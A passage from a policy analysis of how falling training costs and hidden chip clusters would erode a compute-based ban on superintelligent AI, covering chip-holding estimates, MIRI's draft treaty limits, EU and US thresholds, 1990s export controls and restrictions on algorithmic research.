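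Ownership is not the same as use, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
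| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

If each put all its chips on one training run at 40% utilisation, OpenAI could supply 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about eight days and SpaceXAI in about 24 days. These developers are easy to find, so a ban would rely on inspecting them rather than on the cost of training.

Much less is known about the other owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of the world's chips in an "Other" category that it does not break down by size of holding. The companies and institutions outside the five American owners hold about 29% of the total, or 5.8 million H100-equivalents, which is enough for at most 5,800 sets of 1,000. The true number of sets is certainly lower, because cloud companies such as CoreWeave and the larger Chinese firms hold a good part of the 5.8 million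 in much bigger sets.

| H100s running for a year | Compute (FLOP) | Gap to 5 × 10^26 | Years at 2 a year | Years at 3 | Years at 10 | Most sets of this size outside the five companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 580 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5,800 |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 58,000 |
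| 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 2,500 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 360,000 |

At a factor of 3 a year, the number of chips needed falls tenfold about every two years. The number of places inspectors might have to watch can rise tenfold in the same time, although the upper limits in the table overstate that number. According to the treaty proposal, inspectors might not find a set of 1,000 chips. If such a set could stay hidden, the relevant wait is 3.4 years, less than half of the 7.1 years for sixteen chips.

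A hidden actor need not appear in these statistics. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its total for China. It cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into the country in 2024. Those chips went to many buyers, who would have more compute for a single training run if they pooled their clusters.

### Whether the leaders stay ahead

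The same improvements also let large investors reach levels that nobody had reached before, through the performance effect. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the difference in capability between two developers who use the same methods is s × ln(F₁ ÷ F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are their amounts of training compute. Better methods raise both capabilities equally, so if both budgets stay the same, the small developer keeps reaching levels that the large one has already passed, but the difference between them doesn't change. With Ho and colleagues' slope of s = 0.168, a developer with 100,000 chips leads one with sixteen by about 1.5 units, or nearly three years of progress at the recent pace of the best models.

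In practice, compute budgets have not stayed the same. Epoch AI argues that efficiency gains tend to increase spending on compute, because better methods make very large training runs more worthwhile. It sees DeepSeek's improvements to V3 this way, since they should also help at the largest scales, but thinks distillation mostly helps more actors reach existing capabilities.

*Meek Models* makes the case that small budgets eventually catch up even in an open race. In it, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One goes on spending $1,000 per model. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. A model's error follows

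loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

where C here stands for effective compute, which includes the gains from algorithms. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, so the leader gets less and less for its money while the small developer continues to approach the same limit.

With these figures, the leader's advantage peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is down to 0.09, although the leader is then spending more than 300,000 times as much. The timing depends on the exponent for how loss falls with compute, and an older estimate of it puts the peak at about ten years.

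The evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run, the best scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, moved closer to the best scores overall. But when Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used model size as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn from their own attempts rather than from human text, since such models have no fixed body of text to approach.

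*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper that shares all three authors, raises a more basic objection by showing that convergence can depend on the choice of measure. If both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially, their scores on any measure with an upper limit must converge, because both approach the limit. If a measure has no limit and grows reasonably regularly, their scores converge only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Few measures in use grow that slowly.

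In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so small computers have caught up with large ones in the share of games won against people. Large computers may still be ahead in strength against other chess programs. Measures of language models differ in the same way. The share of four-hour tasks that a model completes cannot exceed 100%, but the length of task that it completes half the time has no obvious limit. Ho and colleagues' capability scale has no limit either. A leader that multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year pulls ahead by another 0.2 units a year on that scale.

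This dispute has limited bearing on a possession ban because the banned level is fixed. A small actor passes it when C falls below U, however far ahead others are by then. Fogelson and colleagues agree that many small developers may eventually acquire a capability whose harm comes mainly from crossing a threshold, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. They say that limits on compute delay the spread of such capabilities but do not stop it. They assume that hardware and algorithms keep improving for everyone. If that shared progress stopped, as in the declining-rate example above, the delay could become permanent.

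The dispute does matter for how much damage a small actor could do after passing the level. How many targets someone can attack, and how quickly, still depends on computing power, and sixteen chips can run only a few copies of a large model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large companies could use their many chips to run more defensive models. That may work against hacking, but it may not work in biology, where even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

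### Mistakes that move the date

Confusing dollars with operations can change an estimate by a decade. For GPT-2, the dollar cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of operations needed fell about 1.5-fold. A 2,500-fold gap closes in about 8.5 years at the first rate and 19 at the second. The dollar rate suits an actor who has a fixed budget and can buy new chips every year. It already includes hardware progress, so adding that separately counts it twice. The operations rate is right for an actor who has to keep using the same chips, with a separate allowance for any remaining gain in utilisation.

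A misprinted figure or unit can also throw off the calculation. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a short summary of *Meek Models*, prints the paper's 10^17 operations per dollar as 1,017 operations per second per dollar. Using that figure for U would introduce an error of a factor of about a hundred trillion.

A programme needs compute for experiments as well as for its final training run, and leaving out the experiments is another common mistake. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. If a hidden group needs ten times the final run's compute in total, and must do all the work on the same chips in the same year, the gap grows from a factor of 2,500 to 25,000. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, closing the larger gap takes about two more years. The tenfold allowance doesn't apply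 to a group with a complete recipe to copy.

Forecasters also extend short trends too far. At the GPT-2 speedrun's overall rate of 6.5-fold a year, a 2,500-fold gap would close in about four years, but at its later rate of 1.9-fold it would take twelve. At Scher's steepest rate, 30,000-fold a year, it would close in nine months. Even his longest series covers a fall of only about 150-fold, so applying its rate to a 2,500-fold gap means assuming the trend will continue well beyond the data.

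## Lowering the limits as training becomes cheaper

A legal limit on training compute stops being safe once better methods bring C, the least compute that reaches the banned level, below that limit. Since 2023, advocates of a ban have proposed lowering the limit as C falls. At the faster measured rates of decline, the limit would within a few years forbid training runs that students and small companies can now afford. Lowering it would also do little about hidden developers unless the limit on unmonitored chips fell too. Governments have little experience of tightening a computing limit year after year. They have more often faced pressure to raise such limits, and the United States repeatedly raised those on computer exports in the 1990s.

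### The proposal from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this far too little. His TIME article *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Yudkowsky 2023), also known as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. It said governments should cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and "move it downward over the coming years" as algorithms become more efficient. Yudkowsky would allow no exceptions for governments or armies. He considered one for systems trained only on biology, but would drop it at once if it complicated matters. He did not propose a number for the cap or a way to measure the gain in efficiency.

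The March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes initial caps of 10^27 FLOP on training, more than any system had used by then, and 10^20 operations a second on running a system, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. An international agency could lower the caps to offset better algorithms, or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

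Aguirre also proposes counting the training of a distilled model's teacher toward the model's total, so that the limits would not need to be lowered as quickly. Under that rule, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would count as nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP, although the distillation itself took less than 10^21. Developers could then no longer use distillation to report a total below the limit, but it would still help a hidden developer, who reports nothing.

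He doesn't expect the caps to work forever. He notes that the computation needed for image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, and that if the same held for the most capable AI, a compute limit wouldn't stay useful for long. At that rate, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 in seven and a half years. MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues published later in 2025, sets its initial cap at 10^24 FLOP.

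### The limits in the draft treaty

| What the limit applies to | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| any training run | 10^24 FLOP | prohibited |
| further training of a model made before the treaty | 10^23 FLOP | prohibited |
| any training run, including further training | 10^22 FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
| chips kept together or networked | 16 H100-equivalents | must be in a declared, monitored site |

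Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly below the compute used to train leading open models in 2025 and below the level at which they expect danger with that year's algorithms. The separate limit on further training covers larger models that already exist, which numbered between 50 and 100 by mid-2025. Governments can't recall the published ones, but they can forbid large improvements to them. DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, would have exceeded this limit.

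Nobody needs permission to train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Models below that limit have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed it by accident. Above the limit, a developer has to hand over the training code, give supervised access to all the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run may use only methods on an approved list.

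The draft also requires developers to report either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic does not reduce the reported total.

### Who may lower them, and on what evidence

A technical body would administer the treaty. Its Director-General could change the training limits or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and either could veto any change.

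Scher and colleagues regard the need for consensus as a strength, because neither country could relax the limits alone. But it would also let either country block a reduction it found inconvenient, even as C kept falling. Negotiators could avoid this by writing into the treaty a schedule that lowers the limits every year unless both countries agree to hold them. The countries would then have to agree on a rate before signing, when they would know least about what it should be.

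The evidence would come mostly from tests. The technical body could examine any model trained under its supervision to see what capability a given amount of compute now produces. It would also track new ways to get more out of old models, such as better prompting. These tests would cover declared runs with approved methods, so they would show the progress of people who obey the treaty. A hidden group's better method would not appear in the data until somebody caught the group.

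*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more definite trigger. Regulators would keep a set of broad capability tests and adjust the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. The paper leaves the choice of tests to further research and recommends a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

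A trigger like this measures progress only at capability levels that people may lawfully reach. If permitted models need a third of the compute they needed last year, a regulator has to assume that the compute needed to reach the banned level has also fallen to a third, although rates of decline have varied widely between levels. The limit also moves only after someone has reached the old score with less compute.

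The margin therefore has to cover both the normal fall in C between revisions and the chance of a sudden advance. Suppose regulators revise the limit once a year, C normally falls threefold in that time, and one invention that saves as much compute as the Transformer might arrive without warning. The 2024 study of language models by Ho et al. estimated that the Transformer reduced compute 7.2-fold. The limit would then have to start each year 3 × 7.2, or about 22 times, below the best estimate of C. The other estimates of the Transformer's saving, which grow with scale, would require a larger margin.

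### A schedule of cuts

If C falls tenfold a year, the prohibited level would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in two years to keep pace. With a threefold yearly fall, the same drop would take a little over four years, and with a twofold fall, between six and seven. The table extends the schedule to 10^20 FLOP. Its rental costs assume the price and utilisation of nanochat's January 2026 run, $24 an hour for eight H100s running at half their peak speed.

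| Runs prohibited above | Years at 2-fold | Years at 3-fold | Years at 10-fold | Cost of the largest legal run | Past runs that the cut would newly forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1.7 million | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24), Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24) |
| 10^23 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1 | $170,000 | Qwen3-30B-A3B (7.8 × 10^23), the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model (about 2 × 10^23) |
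| 10^22 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2 | $17,000 | a typical notable model of 2023 (1.3 × 10^22) |
| 10^21 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3 | $1,700 | Facebook's RoBERTa of 2019 (about 4 × 10^21) |
| 10^20 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 4 | $170 | OpenAI's largest GPT-2 (about 9 × 10^20) |

The first limit would stop only companies and well-funded laboratories. The cut to 10^23 would also cover small models that people run on a laptop. By the cut to 10^20, repeating OpenAI's 2019 work would be illegal. nanochat's reproduction of GPT-2, at 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, would still be legal, as would the small experiments that Gundlach and colleagues used to compare old and new designs. A fifth year at the tenfold rate would make nanochat's reproduction illegal too.

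These cuts apply to new training, so people could go on using models they already had. In principle, new models would not be less capable either. If methods have become a hundred times more efficient, a run of 10^22 FLOP produces as good a model as a run of 10^24 FLOP did two years earlier. The lower limit only prevents the improvement that lawful developers would have gained under the old one.

In practice, lawful developers would probably fall behind. The draft treaty allows them to use only approved methods in monitored runs, and it restricts research into better ones. If a hidden group makes the discovery that forces the limit down, the authorities would have good reason not to approve the new method for general use. Everyone else would then have to train with their old methods and a hundredth of the compute they had before.

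The compute needed for different uses also falls at different rates. Suppose a limit falls tenfold a year because the compute needed for a given level of hacking ability falls that fast, while the compute needed for a good weather model only halves each year. After two years, the limit has fallen 100-fold and the weather model's requirement only fourfold. Relative to what they need, forecasters are then allowed 25 times less compute than before.

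### Small users and exceptions

The monitoring limit of 10^22 FLOP would have to fall as well. Otherwise, at the tenfold rate, the prohibited level would reach it after two years, leaving no monitored runs, and the technical body would lose its main source of evidence about efficiency. If the monitoring limit fell at the same rate, it would be 10^20 FLOP after two years, and a student would need American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve a $170 run.

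Most ordinary organisations would notice the falling limits when they trained existing models further. A hospital that adapts a 32-billion-weight model to its own records, using 100 million tokens, needs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Under the draft's first limits, it could do this without telling anyone. If all limits fell tenfold a year, the same training would need approval in less than three years and be illegal in less than four. Approval would also require letting inspectors see patients' records to check them, though the draft has safeguards against leaks of health information.

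Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could allow larger runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, subject to the same vetoes. These exceptions become more important as the limit falls, because a lower limit would otherwise stop more harmless work. For each exception, someone must judge what the model might be able to do besides its stated purpose. That judgement is hardest in biology, the field Yudkowsky thought of exempting. Aguirre wants stricter scrutiny for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and takes no actions by itself.

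A government that wanted to spare lawful users annual cuts could set a low limit at the start and leave it there until C came close. In the example where the banned level needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP at first, a limit of 10^24 FLOP is 500 times lower. C would take 5.7 years to reach that limit if it fell threefold a year, and 2.7 years if it fell tenfold. If savings shrink as training runs shrink, C might settle at 10^25 FLOP, and the limit would never have to move. Annual cuts would then have burdened lawful users heavily for no benefit.

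The argument for cutting the limit every year anyway is that nobody knows C for a level that no model has reached, so a regulator who waits is relying on a margin that may be much smaller than it looks. This worry is weaker for a capability that tested models already have, and there it makes sense to lower the limit only when measurements show that the margin has become too small. For superintelligence, the choice depends on how one weighs the risk of an irreversible error against the certain and growing burden of the cuts.

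### Why the cluster limit has to fall too

The draft's training limit and cluster limit complement each other. On the draft's assumptions, sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical. On the last section's more cautious assumptions, the same chips would need five years.

If the training limit falls to 10^22 FLOP and the cluster limit stays at sixteen, the same chips, on the cautious assumptions, pass the new limit in

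10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds,

or 18 days. On the draft's own assumptions it takes 7.3 days. The law would forbid the run, but the owner could finish it in less than three weeks on chips that no inspector is supposed to watch.

The time needed to reach the training limit on unmonitored chips is the limit divided by the number of chips times the useful speed of each. To keep that time the same, the cluster limit has to fall by the same factor as the training limit. A hundredfold cut in the training limit would therefore reduce the cluster limit from sixteen H100-equivalents to 0.16, about the speed of one high-end gaming card. If the limits fell threefold each year, the cluster limit would be about five H100-equivalents after one year and less than two after the second.

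Scher and colleagues accept this in principle. They write that if algorithms keep improving threefold each year, the cluster size that needs monitoring would shrink at the same rate, and they suggest eight H100-equivalents as a possible next step. Halving the limit would make up for about seven and a half months of progress at the threefold rate, or less than four months at the tenfold rate. But they picked sixteen partly because smaller limits would be less and less feasible to enforce.

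Both limits therefore have to fall. Lowering only the training limit leaves a hidden developer with as much compute as before, and lowering only the cluster limit still lets a monitored site carry out a run of 10^24 FLOP after a run that size has become enough to reach the banned level.

The cluster limit is also slower to change. A government can lower the training limit quickly, and the next run has to comply. When the cluster limit falls, owners whose clusters were previously legal but now exceed it have to declare their chips or move them to monitored sites. The draft allows 120 days for the first round. If C falls tenfold a year, it falls by more than half in those 120 days, so each cut would have to be based on what C is expected to be once owners have complied.

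Smaller clusters are also more numerous and have different kinds of owners. The draft could argue that few private individuals own sixteen H100s. A limit of one or two H100s would cover university departments, small software firms and some enthusiasts. Inspectors would have to find them all, and the owners would have less reason than a large company to expect a visit.

### Thresholds in current law

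Legislators use compute thresholds to decide which developers must report, test or publish safety plans. No threshold in current law bans a capability, but the history of these thresholds still shows how governments revise such numbers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" under the European Union's AI Act, and therefore as posing systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must change this threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", taking into account better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It can do so by a delegated act, which doesn't require Parliament to pass a new law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific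 panel.

On paper, this is close to what a ban needs. A regulator has a standing duty to revise the compute limit, a quick procedure for doing so, and a way to catch a model that reaches the capability with unusually little compute.

So far, the pressure has been to raise the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note in February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April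 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

The Commission has already raised a lower threshold, which helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The threshold was 10^22 FLOP in the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and 10^23 in the final version of July 2025, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the draft treaty's training limit were cut tenfold each year, after one year it would forbid new training runs above the Commission's final threshold.

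Raising the threshold over time is reasonable under these laws because they place their heaviest duties on the most advanced models, which use more compute every year as training budgets grow. A fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary models. A ban, however, targets a fixed capability, which takes less compute every year as algorithms improve, and that is a reason to lower its threshold. Article 51 lets the Commission respond to either trend, so its wording alone does not show whether the threshold will rise or fall.

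American law is less flexible. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but his successor rescinded it. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can lower the threshold, by passing a new statute.

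New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so the 2025 wording may not match the law in force. The distillation clause is still a useful example because it covers a model based on the model it was distilled from, even when its own training is too small to count. But a $5 million minimum would miss most of the distillation that matters for a ban. At nanochat's prices, distilling R1 into the 32-billion-weight Qwen model would cost less than $2,000 in computing.

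### American export limits on computers in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep computing power above a certain level away from others. During the Cold War, it and its allies restricted exports of advanced computers through a committee known as CoCom. CoCom ended in 1994, but the United States kept its own controls because fast computers helped with nuclear weapons design, code-breaking and other military work. It measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

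In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University studied where the limit should lie and introduced a *lower bound of controllability*, the speed of the most powerful computers whose spread a government can't realistically control. A machine's size, price and number sold affect how controllable it is. A government can easily track a room-sized supercomputer that needs the maker's engineers, but not a small server that thousands of dealers sell and buyers can upgrade themselves. A limit below the bound burdens honest exporters without denying the machines to anyone determined to get them.

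They also hold that a limit makes sense only if some important military application needs more speed than the lower bound. Otherwise, everything worth preventing could run on uncontrollable machines, and the controls would serve no purpose.

Goodman and his co-authors put the bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach about 7,000 by 1997. The Clinton administration then allowed computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be sold without a licence to civilian buyers in some fifty countries, including China, Russia and India. The limit for military buyers in those countries was lower, but both limits soon rose.

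| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, or about 1.7-fold a year, and most of the increase came at the end. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under the export rules, and Apple used this in its advertising. Buyers could also link many cheap computers into a cluster faster than any single machine they were allowed to import.

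Congress tried to slow the process after the company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and made the president wait 180 days before a higher notification level took effect. The delay did not make fast computers less common, and Congress later cut it to 60 days.

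In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the evidence behind the limit chosen in 1995. It said the Stanford study lacked empirical evidence or analysis for its conclusion that such computers were uncontrollable, and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them. For AI too, a regulator needs evidence that a limit has become hard to enforce, and exceeding the limit may be harmful even when it has.

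The lower bound of controllability corresponds to U, the compute that an actor can gather unnoticed, although the bound is a speed and U is a total. The needs of the military application correspond to C, so the condition that they exceed the bound corresponds to C > U. American officials raised the limit L as U rose. Under a possession ban, L would have to fall with C, while cheaper chips would raise U and create pressure to raise L.

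### Where the comparison fails

The American rules controlled only exports, so anyone in the United States could buy the same machines, and huge sales of personal computers funded faster processors every year. A treaty that covered the main producing countries would leave no such unregulated home market. Its members could track chips from the factory, which is easier for AI chips than it was for the processors of the 1990s. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced logic chips at about 90%, and they count only two or three large suppliers of the memory that AI chips need.

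That advantage is greatest for large data centres and disappears at the lowest limits in the schedule. The draft acknowledges that there is no sharp line between AI chips and others. Once the cluster limit approaches the speed of a gaming card, inspectors would be trying to control a mass-market product, as export officials were when desktop computers reached the export limit.

A treaty might also keep U from rising as it did in the 1990s. The draft restricts the design of faster AI chips and lets the Executive Council cap the number produced. No export official had comparable power over Intel. But these powers apply to new chips, and existing ones remain until they wear out or someone collects them.

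The most important difference is that raising the limit weakened the export controls less than it would weaken a possession ban. American designers had built the existing nuclear arsenal with much slower computers than those officials were trying to withhold, so a faster machine helped a foreign programme but was not decisive. A weapons designer also still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. Officials could raise the limit, give up control over the less demanding applications and concentrate on the rest. Under a possession ban, the compute limit is meant to prevent the banned model from existing. If the limit has to rise above C because nobody can enforce a lower one, a developer can train that model without exceeding the limit or needing any other scarce material.

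## Restricting the research that makes training cheaper

Governments would have less need to keep lowering the limits if C, the least compute that reaches the banned level, fell more slowly. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore restrict both training and research that reduces the compute needed for training. If this drove most people and money out of the field, it could lengthen a ban by decades. But about half of the methods behind two leading open-weight models took so little compute to develop that a hidden group could have run the published experiments on a few chips. AI systems can also now do part of the researchers' work.

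### What the draft treaty would restrict

In Article VIII of the draft, Scher and colleagues restrict four kinds of research:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capability towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute needed
- methods of spreading training over many unmonitored sites, or of evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
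- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Better training methods lower C, the compute needed for a fixed capability. Distributed training and better chips raise U, the compute that a hidden actor can gather. The list of restricted research can grow to include other approaches to AI, such as brain-inspired designs, which might need far less compute than the limits are based on.

A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. Countries could not conduct, fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, so a company could not escape the rule by hiring someone in one country to operate chips in another.

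Research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks, stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities. That condition will be hard to apply because a new method for adjusting a model's weights, such as Muon, can speed up the training of both medical and general models. Reviewers would also have to judge the method's importance before anyone had tried it at scale.

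### How inspectors would look for forbidden research

Researchers are harder to spot than data centres, so the draft relies on there being few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. Watching 5,000 people is feasible, but most of the GPT-2 speedrun's gain came from work that METR rated shallow or moderate, which many more people could do.

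American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, and the researcher's home government could sit in to prevent misconduct. Officials would also track where these researchers work and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden ones. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in paid peaceful work, as a precedent for offering jobs as well as imposing penalties.

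Whistleblowers would get asylum for themselves and their families, and confidentiality agreements would not bind them. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft models these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse them, though no country has ever requested one under that convention.

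*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding covert projects, and cites an American securities programme that pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected. For companies that declare their work, he prefers automated review of their code.

Inspectors could also check every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A hidden group could still invent such methods, but using them on the largest clusters would reveal them. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because research needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace.

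### How much time a research limit could buy

Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative. Using it to estimate how long a possession ban can hold also requires an assumption about how progress depends on effort.

The table uses the same sixteen chips and 2,500-fold gap as before, and assumes that C fell by a factor of three each year before the restriction. The rate of progress is ln *a*, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor.

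| Research effort that remains | Years if the rate falls in proportion to effort | Years if the rate falls with the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 7 |
| 10% | 71 | 23 |
| 1% | 710 | 71 |

The square-root column represents a field where many researchers duplicate one another's work, so losing most of them slows progress less than their number suggests. Nobody has measured which column is closer to reality.

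Restrictions on chip research also matter. Suppose progress falls in proportion to research effort, and 10% of the effort remains. If chips still double in speed every two years and hidden developers can buy them, the wait shrinks from 71 years to 17.

### Whether a compute limit would slow research by itself

If inventing better training methods required large computers, limits on chips and training runs would slow research even without a law restricting it. Barnett (2025) tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a MIRI study of 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware. Some papers gave too little information to determine one of these figures.

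The last column of this table converts four of his examples to sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Innovation | Purpose | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) | On sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 | 24 minutes |
| Transformer | the basic design of language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 | under 2 hours |
| FlashAttention | speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 27 hours |
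| ZeRO | spreads the memory that training needs over many chips | negligible | 50,000 | too few chips; the original hardware equals about 50 |

Barnett then asked which of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. Limiting total operations to GPT-2's training compute, or hardware to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half. Nine needed almost no operations, many because they compute the same result faster and so can be tested without a full training run. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

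His figures leave out failed experiments, post-training and everything that closed companies keep secret. They often also leave out the later work that showed a method still helped in larger models. On the other hand, the researchers had no reason to limit their compute, as they would under a cap. He also counts every innovation equally, so the blocked half might contain more than half of the benefit, though the Transformer is in the half that a cap would have allowed.

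The compute used to develop new methods has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation that needs training runs will require 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would take sixteen H100s five years. A cap could then slow research much more. But researchers may have used more compute partly because they had bigger computers.

Henry Josephson takes the opposing view in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. His team tested several improvements on a model with 165 million weights. Three that help at any size together cut the compute needed 3.5-fold, whereas he credits the Transformer with a 10- to 50-fold reduction at large scale. He guesses that methods whose benefit depends on scale account for about 99% of the historical gain, and he expects hardware controls to slow progress without stopping it.

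But a method that saves the most at large scale can still be invented without large computers, as the Transformer was. One of Josephson's own examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where it helped little, and it became important as models grew.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2023 survey of upgrades that need little compute, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. The draft's cluster limit would prohibit experiments of that size on unmonitored chips.

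A compute limit therefore probably slows the testing of ideas more than their invention. Testing matters because, as Scher reports, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. But a group with sixteen chips can use at most about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so it only needs methods that work at that scale. It can test an idea at a hundredth of that size in under four days. Barnett's conclusion is therefore the safer assumption for such a group, and a ban meant to slow the group has to restrict the research as well.

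### AI systems as researchers

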